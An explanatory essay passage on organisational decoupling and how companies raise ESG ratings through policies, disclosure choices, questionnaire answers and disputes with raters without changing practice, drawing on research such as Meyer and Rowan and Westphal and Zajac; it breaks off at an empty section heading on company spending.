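# Symbolic Compliance: How Companies Raise Their Ratings Without Changing Their Practice

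## What is decoupling, and why do ratings invite it?

Decoupling is a lasting gap between what an organization formally adopts and what it does or achieves. Sociologists developed the idea in the 1970s, largely with schools and hospitals in mind, but it fits any company that an outside body grades on its conduct, such as a mining firm rated on pollution or an AI developer rated on safety. Suppose a rating firm asks whether a drinks maker has a policy on water, and it doesn't. Someone in the legal department then writes a page committing the company to use water responsibly, the board approves it, and the company posts it on its website. At the next update the rater changes a "no" to a "yes" and the score rises, though the bottling plants draw as much water as before. Nobody has lied, since the rater asked about a policy and the company now has one.

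A published record closely resembles this invented case. The finance paper *ESG Ratings Management* (Cornaggia and Cornaggia, 2024) uses monthly data from Sustainalytics, a firm that rates companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) records and sells the ratings mainly to investors. The paper prints one unnamed company's full entries for September and October 2011. Between those two months, the company's score for programmes and targets to reduce water use rose from 25 to 100, the maximum. The company may have announced something new, or it may have had a programme for years and only then told the rater. Investors could not tell from the rating whether water use fell, because none of the 23 environmental indicators (separately scored items) that Sustainalytics applied to the company recorded how much water it used.

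### Meyer and Rowan's argument

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, wanted to explain why modern organizations have so many departments, programmes and written procedures. Researchers kept finding rules that staff broke and decisions that nobody carried out, which suggested that formal structure did not govern the work and so could not exist only to coordinate it. This counted against the standard answer, which Meyer and Rowan trace to Max Weber, that formal structure is the most effective way to coordinate complicated work.

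Their own answer is legitimacy. A society comes to hold rulelike beliefs about what a proper organization contains, such as a personnel department or a safety programme. Meyer and Rowan call these beliefs myths because people take them for granted whatever the results, though the beliefs may still be true. Law, professional training and the courts' idea of negligence all reinforce them. Having the expected parts makes an organization look prudent rather than careless, and makes it easier to borrow and attract support. For example, a building needs No Smoking signs even if no one enforces them, because an owner without signs could be accused of negligence. Meyer and Rowan also remark that economists' forecasts can help persuade investors to accept a plan even if no one reads, understands or believes them.

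The parts an organization is expected to have often fit its work badly. The rules behind them are general, so a curriculum the government requires may be wrong for the pupils in a particular classroom. Some parts cost money without adding to output. A university that hires a Nobel laureate, for example, gains prestige and perhaps grants but gets less teaching for its money. The expectations also come from different sources, so they can contradict one another.

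Meyer and Rowan consider four ways an organization can respond when the structure outsiders expect does not suit its work, and they find fault with each. It can refuse the structure, but then it loses the support that comes with it. It can conform rigidly and cut itself off from outsiders, but they will lose patience when it cannot deal with them. It can admit that the structure does not suit the work, but this destroys the legitimacy the structure was meant to provide. It can promise reform, but this concedes that the present arrangement is wrong.

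So organizations keep the formal structure, let the work go on as circumstances require, and loosen the connection between the two. Managers leave the awkward details to professionals, state goals vaguely, and avoid gathering figures that would show how the structure and the work compare. Hospital managers, for example, know how many patients were treated but prefer not to dwell on how many were cured. Close inspection would expose the discrepancy, so managers keep it light or turn it into a ritual. Accrediting agencies and boards of trustees also tend to accept credentials at face value, because looking harder would suggest that people are not doing their jobs. The arrangement depends on a general presumption of good faith, and Meyer and Rowan call that confidence "in no way fraudulent". People who are committed to the official picture often work hard behind the scenes to live up to it.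 Meyer and Rowan take no position on whether such organizations serve society well or badly overall.

Their article is purely theoretical. It illustrates six propositions and lists ways others might test them. It predicts that the harder an organization's output is for outsiders to judge, the more the organization depends on looking right, and the more common decoupling should be. Customers and governments can inspect a car and discredit a bad one, but nobody can so easily discredit a high school graduate. Much of what conduct ratings cover is also hard to judge, since an investor cannot, for example, observe the bribes that a bribery policy prevented.

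### Two different gaps

Later researchers mostly understood the decoupling Meyer and Rowan described as a gap between policy and practice, which Haack and Schoeneborn (2014), in *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?*, call the classic notion. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argued that this reading obscured another gap, between means and ends, which they consider more common and more consequential.

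The drinks maker can illustrate both. Suppose its water policy requires every plant to meter the water it draws and report each quarter, but no plant ever buys a meter. This is policy–practice decoupling, and a visit to a plant would expose it. Now suppose every plant buys meters, staff log the readings, and an auditor confirms the logs, but the strain on local water supplies stays the same because nearly all the water in a bottle of lemonade went into growing the sugar, which the policy does not cover. This is means–ends decoupling, in which the company carries out the policy but the policy does little for its purpose. A plant visit would find everything in order, so a rating would have to measure the outcome to detect the problem.

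### How a rating is put together

At bottom most ratings are weighted sums. The rater scores the company on each indicator, multiplies each score by a weight, and adds up the products:

rating = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Here s is the score on an indicator and w is its weight in the overall rating. Under the method Sustainalytics used until 2019, scores ran from 0 to 100 and the weights for a company summed to 100%. The water item in the 2011 entry had a weight of 2%, so a jump of 75 points added 0.02 × 75 = 1.5 points to the overall rating. That is a small gain, but the average company in Cornaggia and Cornaggia's sample had about 63 indicators, and it could raise its scores on several of them in the same way. Only 17 different scores appeared in the data, and the most common were 0 and 100, because many indicators were in effect yes-or-no questions.

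The London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG), another large rater, gives a company a yes-or-no score of 1 or 0 on nearly all of some 220 indicators, according to its *ESG Scores and ESG Scores Plus scoring methodology* (2026). LSEG adds up the points within twelve themes, such as water use or labour relations, converts each sum to a mark between 0 and 5, and weights the themes by how much they matter in the company's industry.

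Indicators differ in what they measure. Preparedness indicators cover whether a company has a policy, a programme or a responsible committee. Disclosure indicators cover whether it publishes information, and performance indicators measure its conduct or results. Sustainalytics lists a formal environmental policy as an example of preparedness, participation in the Carbon Disclosure Project (a scheme through which companies report their emissions) as an example of disclosure, and carbon intensity as an example of performance. The data provider ESG Book similarly distinguishes preparation, such as safety training, from outcomes, such as injury rates.

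On water, for example, LSEG's general rules give a company one point for having a policy and another for publishing a figure, however bad. A separate point goes to companies whose fresh water use relative to revenue is in the lowest quarter among their peers. The drinks maker can earn the first two points without using any less water. It might even earn the third by raising its prices, since higher revenue lowers the ratio. A rival that halved its water use but published nothing would get no point for the saving.

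How much of a typical score depends on paperwork is hard to determine, because it depends on who classifies the indicators. Cornaggia and Cornaggia classify all 163 Sustainalytics indicators, counting 64 as measures of preparedness, 12 of disclosure and 87 of performance. But some of the performance indicators could also be counted as paperwork, such as having an environmental management system or signing the UN Global Compact, a voluntary pledge.

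In *Uncovering ESG Ratings*, Ferro, Marazzina and Stocco (2025) used LSEG data downloaded in 2023 to train statistical models to reproduce LSEG's scores in ten categories. They kept the indicators that the models needed and labelled each one as either performance or "aspirational", a class that includes policies, targets and reporting. They then estimated each category's weight in the final score. By their estimate, about 60% of the score rested on aspirational items and 40% on results. All 8 of the indicators they kept in human rights were aspirational, as were 10 of 13 in resource use, but only 10 of 33 in company management. The split is approximate because LSEG did not disclose the weights of individual indicators, so the researchers counted the indicators instead. It also describes LSEG's older method. The 2026 rules cap a company's score on a theme at 3 out of 5 unless it meets certain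 key indicators, which LSEG presents as a check on greenwashing.

### What an analyst can see from a desk

An analyst can confirm that a policy exists by opening it. Disclosure is even easier to check, because publishing the figure is enough to satisfy the indicator. Performance is harder to check because it happens in a plant or a supplier's field, and the analyst learns of it through a report, usually the company's own. LSEG (2026) uses only public information, much of it from company reports and websites, and states that it cannot guarantee the information's accuracy. Sustainalytics also sends its finished profile to the company for comment (Oxford Law Blogs, 2023), which gives the company another chance to present its own account. Properly checking a single water figure would require access to the meters, an agreed list of which sites count, and several years of readings to distinguish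 a real saving from the effect of a wet summer or a closed plant.

Few raters have the resources to do that. Cornaggia and Cornaggia report that Sustainalytics covers more than 20,000 companies. At 63 indicators per company, a rater of that size would have to keep well over a million scores current.

Raters can assess some performance without visiting a company. LSEG lists twelve performance indicators with fixed thresholds. Six concern boards and shareholder meetings, such as whether most directors are independent, and two concern whether a certificate covers the whole company. The other four are employee deaths, the gender pay gap, fines for corruption, and fines for environmental offences. These four reflect conduct much more directly, though two years without a fine can mean either that a company behaved well or that no one inspected it.

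A rater's list of indicators resembles the expectations described in Meyer and Rowan's 1977 theory. It names the parts a proper company should have, but the rater has written them down and given each a weight. A rating is also a form of inspection, which should threaten decoupled organizations under Meyer and Rowan's theory. An inspection that checks only documents doesn't threaten them, because it rewards their formal structure and leaves their work unchanged.

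There are still good reasons to use preparedness indicators. Results arrive late, serious accidents are so rare that a year without one proves little, and an investor has reason to worry about a company with no bribery policy at all. LSEG says plainly that its score assesses policies, systems and processes. Readers go wrong when they treat the total score as a measure of conduct.

### Fraud, delay and greenwashing

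Symbolic compliance means meeting a demand in form, with a document, an office or a signature, while conduct changes little. Fraud requires a deliberate falsehood. The drinks maker commits fraud if it reports a water figure that its managers know to be wrong, but generally not if it posts a genuine policy that nobody acts on. The distinction is less clear when managers sign a promise they never meant to keep. Often, though, managers have no such plan. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, drew on 359 interviews about 17 multinational companies and found that decoupling can be intentional or can emerge without intent.

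Honest delay is harder to tell apart from symbolic compliance, and raters may be unable to do so on the day of scoring. A company that will install meters next year can post the same page and earn the same point as one that never will. The difference shows only over time, which is why decoupling is defined as a lasting gap. The acceptable delay depends on the task. A year is reasonable for fitting meters in forty plants but hard to excuse for naming the person in charge of them.

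Greenwashing, making an environmental record look better than it is, partly overlaps with symbolic compliance. A company can greenwash through advertising alone, with no policy or rater involved, and it can do so by lying. It can also comply symbolically on matters unrelated to the environment, for example by appointing an ethics officer whom no one consults. The drinks maker's page on water is both greenwashing and symbolic compliance if the company uses it to suggest that its plants have become more careful.

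## How often do companies adopt policies that they do not carry out?

For years after Meyer and Rowan's article, most of the evidence for decoupling came from close studies of single organizations. One study described a small college whose affirmative action officer issued the policy statements the law required while preserving discretion over hiring and promotion. Such studies can show that a gap between policy and practice exists, but not how common it is. To count gaps across hundreds of companies, researchers needed policies whose use was publicly recorded, and they found such records in executive pay, share purchases and pollution reports. In the best-known sample, about half of the new pay plans went unused. None of the studies drew company policies at random, so the rate for corporate policies in general is unknown.

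### Executive pay plans

A long-term incentive plan makes part of a chief executive's pay depend on meeting profit goals over three to six years. Large American investors pressed companies to adopt such plans in the 1980s, but chief executives had reason to dislike them because the plans put their pay at risk. Companies describe their plans and list any awards in the proxy statement, which they mail to shareholders before the annual meeting. Researchers can therefore check whether a board that adopted a plan ever used it.

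Westphal and Zajac (1994), in *Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans*, studied 570 companies over two decades to see whether they used the incentive plans they adopted. Unused plans were especially common where the chief executive was powerful and where the company had been performing poorly. Early adopters were more likely to be serious about tying pay to shareholders' interests, while later adopters more often seemed to want the legitimacy that having a plan had come to confer.

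*The Symbolic Management of Stockholders* (Westphal and Zajac, 1998) gives the clearest count, from a second sample of 408 large and medium-sized US companies. These companies adopted 197 new plans between 1985 and 1991 but made no awards under 102 of them (52%). Awards under the other 95 averaged 26% of the chief executive's total pay, but the smallest was only 2%, so a few of the plans counted as used were close to token.

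Every company in the sample that used its plan made the first award when it adopted the plan, so genuine delay is a poor explanation for the unused plans. However, the records ended in 1992, so a company that adopted a plan in 1991 had little time to use it.

### What investors paid for

In the same study, Westphal and Zajac tested whether shareholders could tell the two groups apart. They calculated each company's excess return, which is the return on its shares minus the return expected for shares of similar risk. Over the two days ending when a company mailed its proxy statement, the average excess return was 1.85% for companies that used their plans and 2.13% for companies that did not. The difference was not statistically significant. About a year later, companies with unused plans had kept a gain of almost 2%.

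The explanation a company gave for its plan made more difference than whether it used the plan. About half of the proxy statements presented the plan as a way to align the chief executive's interests with those of shareholders. Among companies that never used their plans, those that gave this explanation gained 2.83% over the two days, while the others gained 1.37%. The same researchers had found earlier that the plans themselves did not differ according to the explanation given.

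Companies normally announced a plan and its first awards in the same document, so a careful investor could see that a new plan had not yet paid anything, but could not tell whether it ever would. Large institutions were no better than small shareholders at spotting unused plans. Share prices rose after companies adopted plans they didn't use, regardless of how much of the stock institutions held.

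A proxy statement also contains other news, which may account for part of these gains. One earlier study of such plans found no significant market reaction in a sample that included smaller companies. The comparison between used and unused plans is more reliable than the size of the gain, because other news should affect both groups about equally.

An unused plan also reduced pressure on the board. Shareholders at the time wanted companies to stop letting one person serve as both chief executive and chair of the board. Westphal and Zajac estimated that companies that had recently adopted a plan without using it had less than half the odds of separating the two jobs in a given year, compared with companies that had adopted none. Shareholders may also have missed out on better company results. Flammer and Bansal (2017) studied shareholder proposals on long-term executive pay that came to a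 close vote, where passage is nearly a matter of chance, and found that adopting them raised the company's value and operating performance.

### Share buybacks

In a share buyback programme, the board authorizes the company to buy a stated number of its own shares, usually without saying exactly when. Investors tend to read the announcement as a sign of confidence or a promise not to waste cash on expansion. Westphal and Zajac (2001), in *Decoupling Policy from Practice*, examined 412 US companies that adopted 544 programmes between September 1986 and December 1990, up from 148 in the previous five years.

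For each of the five years after adoption, the study measured the shares a company bought as a percentage of those still available under the programme. The average was 9% a year. At that rate, a company would buy about 38% of the authorized shares in five years and leave 62%. This rough estimate is close to the study's figure for the same companies' earlier programmes, which left an average of 57% of the shares unbought. Some companies bought far more than others.

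A shortfall is weaker evidence for buybacks than for pay plans, because a buyback programme permits purchases without requiring them. A price war or an unexpected research project can use up the cash. Baker, Veit and Powell note in *Stock Repurchases And False Signals* that it is illegal for a company to deliberately announce a larger purchase than it expects to make. But a shortfall alone doesn't prove that a company did this. Westphal and Zajac reply that shortfalls caused by unforeseen events should be unrelated to who holds power on the board, but the shortfalls they found were related to it.

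Westphal and Zajac combined four signs of a chief executive's power into one index: long service relative to the directors, a large share of directors who arrived after the chief executive, also serving as board chair, and low share ownership among directors. Companies with a higher index bought back fewer shares. Companies also bought back fewer if their directors sat on the boards of other companies that had not completed their buyback programmes, or if they had themselves adopted a pay plan and not used it. Westphal and Zajac conclude that companies learn decoupling from one another and from their own past, and carry it from one policy to another.

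These effects were statistically significant but small. A one-standard-deviation increase in the chief executive's power was associated with a fall of about 0.4 percentage points in annual purchases, which averaged 9%. The model better explains which companies were somewhat more likely to fall short than why shortfalls were so common.

Investors' liking for buybacks was fairly new. According to Kellogg Insight's *(When and How) Do Markets Learn?* (2008), later research by Zajac and Westphal showed that share prices tended to fall when companies announced buybacks until the mid-1980s, then began to rise as beliefs about good management changed. The researchers found no sign that investors responded less favourably to announcements as unfinished programmes accumulated.

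### A safety code without penalties

Voluntary programmes are harder to evaluate, because a company that joins one may already have been better or worse than its rivals. One large test came from the US chemical industry, whose main trade association launched Responsible Care in 1989. The launch followed an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, that killed thousands, and a decade in which the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Every member of the association had to adopt the programme, which contained more than 100 management practices.

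The practices specified what companies had to set up but not what results they had to achieve. Members had to keep reducing waste, for instance, but there was no minimum reduction, so a scheme to save office paper could have qualified. Companies graded their own progress each year and submitted the result with the chief executive's signature. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had not expelled any company for falling short.

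In 2000, King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with non-members, using the reports on toxic emissions that US factories must file with the government. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its danger, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated what a facility of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit, and scored each facility on the difference:

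relative emissions = actual emissions − expected emissions

Companies that joined Responsible Care were larger and better known than those that stayed out, and they polluted more for their size and line of business. After 1990 they improved on this measure more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox compared each company's record before and after joining, the difference was no longer statistically significant, partly because few companies joined or left during the period. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that Responsible Care made its members cleaner, but only weak reason to think it made them worse.

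The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Members kept improving at about their earlier pace, while non-members sped up. King and Lenox suggest that non-members may have done so because the programme turned outside attention towards them.

King and Lenox measured emissions but did not check whether members followed the code. In their data, a member that carried out all 100 practices without reducing its emissions would look the same as one that ignored them. The study therefore cannot separate means–ends decoupling from policy–practice decoupling, or show what share of members complied. It also leaves out much of what the code covered, such as worker safety and emergency planning, where members may have done better. If members reported their emissions more carefully than other companies did, they would have looked dirtier than they were.

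### Reporting the good news

A company can also join a disclosure programme and choose what to disclose. Under a 1992 law, the US Department of Energy ran a registry in which companies could record their cuts in greenhouse gases. The department's *Guidelines for Voluntary Greenhouse Gas Reporting* (2006) describe the original rules as intentionally flexible, to attract as many participants as possible. Companies could decide which gases to report. The programme did little checking. According to GAO's *Reporting of Greenhouse Gas Emissions Reductions*, a review by Congress's audit office, it checked the reports for arithmetic and consistency and had companies certify their own accuracy. Companies could hope for good publicity and, if Congress ever limited emissions, for valuable credits.

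Electric utilities were a good group to test because they also had to report their fuel use to a federal regulator, and emissions can be calculated from fuel use. *Strategic environmental disclosure* (Kim and Lyon, 2011) compared those records with what the utilities reported to the registry. As a group, participants reported reductions while their actual emissions rose, and the emissions of utilities that did not participate fell. In an earlier version of the study, emissions rose at about 60% of participants, according to the University of Michigan's *Power companies turn on the greenwash*.

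The reports made participants look cleaner than they were, but they need not have been false. A utility could truthfully record the savings from one improved plant while burning more coal at the others. Participants also tended to be large companies, and a utility's emissions can rise simply because it sells more electricity. Carbon intensity, or emissions per unit of output, allows for that growth, and Kim and Lyon found that taking part neither raised nor lowered it significantly.

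*Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure* (Marquis, Toffel and Zhou, 2016) examined whether 4,750 public companies in 45 countries published their relatively harmless environmental figures and held back the damaging ones, using data from 2004 to 2007. A company that reports its office recycling but omits its smokestack emissions can look open on a simple count of disclosures. The most environmentally damaging companies were less likely to report selectively, especially in countries where they faced more scrutiny. However, the study covers only what companies disclose, so it does not show whether they reduced their pollution.

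Some certified companies carry out a standard poorly, even though certification, unlike self-reporting, requires an outside auditor's approval. ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, requires a company to have a working system of goals, procedures and reviews, but sets no limit on pollution. *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (Aravind and Christmann, 2011) compared certified facilities and found that those that had put the standard into practice thoroughly had better environmental performance than those that had done so poorly. Customers could not tell the two groups apart by the certificate alone, because both held the same one.

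### What predicts a gap, and where the studies disagree

A powerful chief executive is the best-supported predictor that a company will not carry out a policy it has adopted, but the evidence comes from one research team, which studied policies that chief executives had personal reasons to resist. Few chief executives stand to lose pay over a policy on water or waste, so the finding may not apply to such policies.

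The evidence on late adoption conflicts. Late adopters of pay plans were more likely to leave them unused, but King and Lenox found little difference between the companies that joined Responsible Care after 1990 and those already in it. This may be because the two practices spread differently. Pay plans caught on gradually, so latecomers could adopt them because they were fashionable, whereas the association required all its members to join Responsible Care from the start, including companies that might not have chosen to.

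The effect of scrutiny seems to depend on who is watching and what they look at. In the worldwide study, companies more exposed to scrutiny made more balanced disclosures. Yet Westphal and Zajac found that companies with more institutional shareholders bought back a smaller part of the stock they had said they would buy. They suggest that these investors cared about the formal signs of good management and were more willing to accept them because their stakes were too large to sell easily. Utilities under strong pressure from regulators were more likely to join the registry, while those under pressure from environmental groups were more likely to stay out. Kim and Lyon take this second result as a hint that the groups already saw the registry as greenwash.

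The lack of penalties is the most natural explanation for the Responsible Care result, but the study had no similar chemical programme with penalties for comparison. King and Lenox point instead to the US nuclear industry, whose own safety body had the backing of a government regulator and was, by one scholar's account, highly successful. Nuclear operators were also fewer and competed less, so penalties may not fully explain that success. By 2002 the chemical industry had tightened its approach by replacing the old codes and adding a mandatory security programme with outside verification, an industry representative told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002).

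Penalties also have to fit the behaviour. GAO notes that falsifying data reported to the greenhouse gas registry was a crime, but a law against false figures does not cover a company that reports accurate figures and leaves out the unflattering ones.

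## How does a company raise its score without changing much?

Most ways of raising a rating without changing conduct are legal, and many are ordinary office work. Suppose the drinks maker receives a middling score, and the board asks its sustainability manager for a better one by next year. The manager has two assistants and no authority over the bottling plants, but can read the rater's method, ask the legal department for the missing policies, propose a committee, and persuade the chief executive to sign a few pledges. The manager can then fill in the questionnaire, choose which figures to publish, and dispute the rater's draft.

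Most of the evidence on how companies raise their scores without changing much comes from interviews with the managers responsible. *The politics of reactivity* (Slager and Gond, 2022) draws on the largest set, with 75 managers at 60 multinational companies. About two thirds of the companies were headquartered in Europe, and none had ratings poor enough to count as a laggard. The interviews therefore provide little evidence about companies that score badly or ignore ratings. Managers may also have described their own work too favorably, and several suspected other companies of gaming the ratings.

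### Reading the method

Companies usually start with a gap analysis. The manager lists the rater's indicators, marks those the company already satisfies, and sorts the rest by the points they would add and the work they would take. A manager at an energy company, interviewed for ERM Sustainability Institute's *Rate the Raters 2025* (2025), described using raters' questionnaires "as a mirror". The gaps show the company which disclosures it lacks, and it then decides what it can achieve in the coming year. A manager in Slager and Gond's study compared the company's points with its competitors' on each criterion to choose what to work on next.

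A gap analysis can uncover a real weakness, for example that nobody at the drinks maker records injuries among contract drivers. But it also lists items that take an afternoon next to items that take years. LSEG gives as much credit for having a water policy as for using little water, so a manager with a year to show results will start with the policy.

Some points depend on wording alone. One manager told Slager and Gond that a rater had been about to deduct points because the company had not used a particular word, which the manager could no longer remember. The manager complained that too many of the questions were "about what you say, and not about what you do". A company can recover such points by editing a paragraph. If it already does what the paragraph describes, the edit makes its score more accurate, even though its practice has not changed.

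Companies have to repeat this reading because raters revise their methods. Managers keep in touch with raters partly to hear about changes that could affect their company's results. One respondent to ERM's survey had seen a rater score the same answers differently from one year to the next.

### Policies, committees and pledges

A missing policy is usually the cheapest gap to close. The drinks maker's lawyers can draft a page from the rater's wording and competitors' published policies in time for the next board meeting. The cost of carrying it out depends on how much it promises. A commitment to "use water responsibly" doesn't require any plant manager to do anything, whereas critics can check a commitment to cut water use per bottle by a tenth within three years, with a named executive in charge. If the rater asks only whether a policy exists, both versions earn the same point, so the company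 has good reason to write the vague one.

A committee works in much the same way. The drinks maker can appoint three directors who meet twice a year to hear the manager's presentation, or it can add sustainability to the duties of an existing committee. To change what happens at the plants, the committee would need something like a budget or the power to delay a new well. A question about whether the committee exists would not reveal whether it has either.

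Signing an initiative is quicker still, and raters can easily confirm it if the organizers publish a list of members. The company gets credit when it signs, before it has done what it promised, and it may never do it. A statement of principles requires less than a programme such as Science-Based Targets, which encourages companies to set targets for cutting their carbon emissions, but a company can set a target without meeting it. Even a long and detailed pledge can change little, as the record of Responsible Care suggests.

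Interviewees said less about policies, committees and pledges than about the later steps, perhaps because companies of this size already had most of the expected documents. The better evidence here is statistical. Cornaggia and Cornaggia conclude from Sustainalytics' monthly scores that companies manage their ratings by taking part in the rating process.

### Answering the questionnaire

Some raters, including S&P Global, EcoVadis and CDP (formerly the Carbon Disclosure Project), ask companies to supply detailed information. Others, such as MSCI and Sustainalytics, gather public information and often let the company correct it. Answering the detailed questionnaires can take up much of a department's year. One manager told Slager and Gond that the company was about to spend two full months answering a single rater, RobecoSAM, whose assessment S&P Global has since taken over.

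A well-prepared answer fills every box and cites a supporting document. Documents became more important in 2023, when S&P Global began asking companies for links to public material instead of letting them type information into its system, according to SustainAbility Institute by ERM's *Rate the Raters 2023* (2023). Outsiders can now read the evidence, which is an improvement. But the change also gives companies a reason to publish a document for every practice they want credit for, and it puts companies that do good work without writing it up at a disadvantage.

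A company can also choose how much of its business an answer covers. One manager told Slager and Gond that the company kept its employment data in 55 separate systems in different countries. It could not assemble worldwide workforce figures, so it gave figures from its home country. Another manager believed that some companies' numbers covered only 30 or 40% of their activities. The first manager had a practical excuse, but partial coverage can affect a score in the same way whether or not it is deliberate. If the drinks maker's safest plants are at home, reporting only its home injury rate will make the whole group look safer than it is. A rater can allow for this if it records how much of the company each figure covers.

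Companies also choose which questionnaires to answer. Slager and Gond found that managers weighed a rater's reputation, the importance of its clients, and the score they expected. Some preferred FTSE4Good, a stock index with fixed entry standards, to the Dow Jones Sustainability Index, which admits only the top performers. ERM's surveys suggest that companies have become more selective. The share dealing with more than ten raters fell from 19% in 2023 to 8% in 2025, when 45% dealt with three to five. New reporting laws are a likelier reason for the fall than gaming, since they had added to the workload of the small teams that also answer questionnaires. A company that ignores a questionnaire may still be rated, because many raters can work from public information alone.

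### Choosing what to show

Companies in Italy seem to respond to ratings most often by publishing more information. Clementino and Perkins (2020) interviewed companies operating there, most of them utilities, for *How do companies respond to environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings?* According to The Fifth Estate's summary of the research, *After Juukan Gorge can anyone ever believe an ESG rating again*, companies most often published more information about the matters the rater had assessed, in a format that suited the rater. Fewer changed their policies, practices or results, and those that introduced new policies were already actively trying to meet the raters' criteria.

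Clementino and Perkins's findings lead them to doubt that ratings do much to improve companies' sustainability performance. Extra disclosure still has some value, though. If the drinks maker had measured its water use for years and now publishes the figures, investors learn how much water it uses.

Companies also choose which results to publicize after they receive their scores. Several companies in Slager and Gond's study reported only the parts of a rating on which they beat their competitors. Others publicized a single rating, such as one for environmental performance, because it was their best. This raises the average score that customers and investors see without raising any actual score. Companies often have differing results to choose from. Of the 56 companies that Slager and Gond could compare across raters, 31 ranked as high performers with one rater and as average with another.

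Slager and Gond cite earlier research in which some highly rated companies kept quiet about their ratings because they feared being accused of hypocrisy.

### Disputing the draft

Many raters let a company review its profile, often before publication. A pulp and paper producer in South America told ERM that more than half of the information in one data provider's analysis needed adjusting. In its 2025 report, ERM advises companies to take part in these reviews, explain the context of their figures, and discuss changes in method with the raters that matter most to them.

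Even truthful corrections can push a score too high, because a company has little reason to report mistakes in its favour. Suppose a rater makes ten errors about the drinks maker, each worth one point. Five raise the score and five lower it, so they happen to cancel out and the total is right. The company correctly points out only the five that lower its score. Once the rater fixes them, the score is five points too high.

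Some disputes are about the comparison group. One energy company no longer had the middle part of its gas business, but the Dow Jones index kept it among gas distributors against its wishes, and it dropped out of the index for 2008–9. Managers at French companies objected that several ratings used British and American categories that were a poor fit for French rules on diversity and governance. A company that wins such a dispute can move up a ranking simply because it is now compared with weaker rivals.

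A few companies go further and threaten raters with legal action. A manager at a defence company told Slager and Gond that the company had done this a few times, but only over statements it considered untrue and badly misleading, and that the raters tended to remove them. A reader of the final profile can't tell whether the rater removed a mistake or an embarrassing fact.

Raters can also close this route. JUST Capital, a nonprofit rater in the United States, suspended its company review period in 2025 and cut its data points from 236 to 85. These changes leave less room for lobbying but also fewer chances to catch errors.

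### How companies combine the tactics

Slager and Gond sorted what managers told them into four responses to ratings. The most common was grumbling, in which managers complained about the workload and doubted that investors use the results. Contesting meant challenging a rater's data, methods or categories. Cherry-picking meant choosing both the raters and what to tell them. The fourth, which they call microstatactivism, was using a rating inside the company to win attention, money or status for sustainability work.

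Most managers mixed these responses. In Slager and Gond's sample, 45% of cases combined contesting with internal use, which the researchers call pragmatic, and 45% combined grumbling with cherry-picking, which they call cynical. A company could belong to both groups, so the figures can't be added together. Neither figure measures symbolic compliance, because a manager can grumble and cherry-pick at a company that is cutting its emissions, and a company can use ratings internally to justify spending on better paperwork.

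One manager's story illustrates that last possibility. The company had finished fourth in its industry when only the top three qualified for a Dow Jones index. The board and the owners took it personally, and the next year they told the manager to get the company back in, with whatever resources that required. Many sustainability managers would welcome such pressure from the top. But the help this manager described was in getting information out of colleagues, which could raise the score without any change at the plants.

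The pragmatic mixture was more common at highly rated companies and at those whose raters disagreed about them. A smaller German study, *Corporate Management of Environmental, Social, and Governance Ratings and Rating Divergence* (Hauch, 2025), found a similar pattern. It sorted 13 listed companies into Passive Receivers, Selective Engagers, Responsive Optimizers and Proactive Navigators. Companies with better ESG performance were more active, both in coordinating the work internally and in dealing with raters. Thirteen cases are too few to establish why. Companies with a good record have more to gain from making sure raters see it, but an active company may also look better on paper than a passive one with the same record.

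Clementino and Perkins also arrived at four types, based on whether companies conformed to ratings or resisted them, and how. A company's response depended on whether its managers believed a good score would bring benefits and whether the rater's demands fitted the company's strategy. So the same rating can lead one company to change a practice, another to reformat its report, and a third to do nothing. Interviews can show this range of responses, but not how often each one raises a score.

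### What consultants do

A company that lacks the staff for this work can hire a consultant to run the gap analysis, compare the company with its competitors, suggest policies, collect the figures and draft the sustainability report, from which raters will take much of their information.

Companies often hire consultants in ways that limit what the consultants can change. According to an account in The Conversation, which draws on one author's earlier work as a sustainability reporting professional in Indonesia, companies often treat the report as a project with a deadline, so the consultant sees little of the business. The client decides whom the consultant may talk to, and employees supply much of the data by quickly filling in generic forms. Management then reviews the draft and decides what to publish. A consultant who discovers that the drinks maker's wells are running low can include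 this in the draft, but management can remove it.

Gond, Brès and Mosonyi (2024), in *Consultants as discreet corporate change agents for sustainability*, are more hopeful about consultants, though not uncritical. They identify six roles for consultants, including engineers who supply tools for measurement and diagnosis, and market builders who create demand for sustainability services. Hiring a well-known firm can give a company's own staff more influence. At one energy company, the finance department refused to support the sustainability team's attempts at measurement, but became an ally after the team replaced a specialist auditor with PwC, a large accounting firm. Gond and colleagues also warn that consultants may sell the same tool to very different companies, and that clients can become so absorbed in the tool that they lose sight of its purpose. This could lead to means–ends decoupling.

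There is little evidence on whether hiring consultants raises a company's scores or changes its conduct. Gond and colleagues describe consultants' effect inside companies as largely hidden because consultants keep their clients' business confidential, clients come to treat the consultants' tools as their own, and executives prefer to credit themselves with successes. Researchers also tend to study either consultants or the managers who hire them, and seldom how the two work together.

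Comparing companies with and without consultants would not show whether consultants raise scores. A company may hire one because its score has just dropped or because a new chief executive cares about the subject, and in either case the score might have risen anyway. A convincing study would need to compare companies that started from similar positions and track their conduct as well as their scores.

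Some advice comes from the raters' own corporate groups. For *Understanding the UK ESG Ratings Market*, Botsis, Ennis and colleagues (2025) surveyed 26 rating providers on behalf of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority. Many of the providers, or their parent groups, sold other products or services to the companies they rated. In a separate survey of financial firms that use ratings, a quarter reported concerns about conflicts of interest and governance. Many raters therefore have a commercial reason to stay on good terms with the companies they assess, although these surveys do not show that buying a service improves a score.

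### What companies spend, and why

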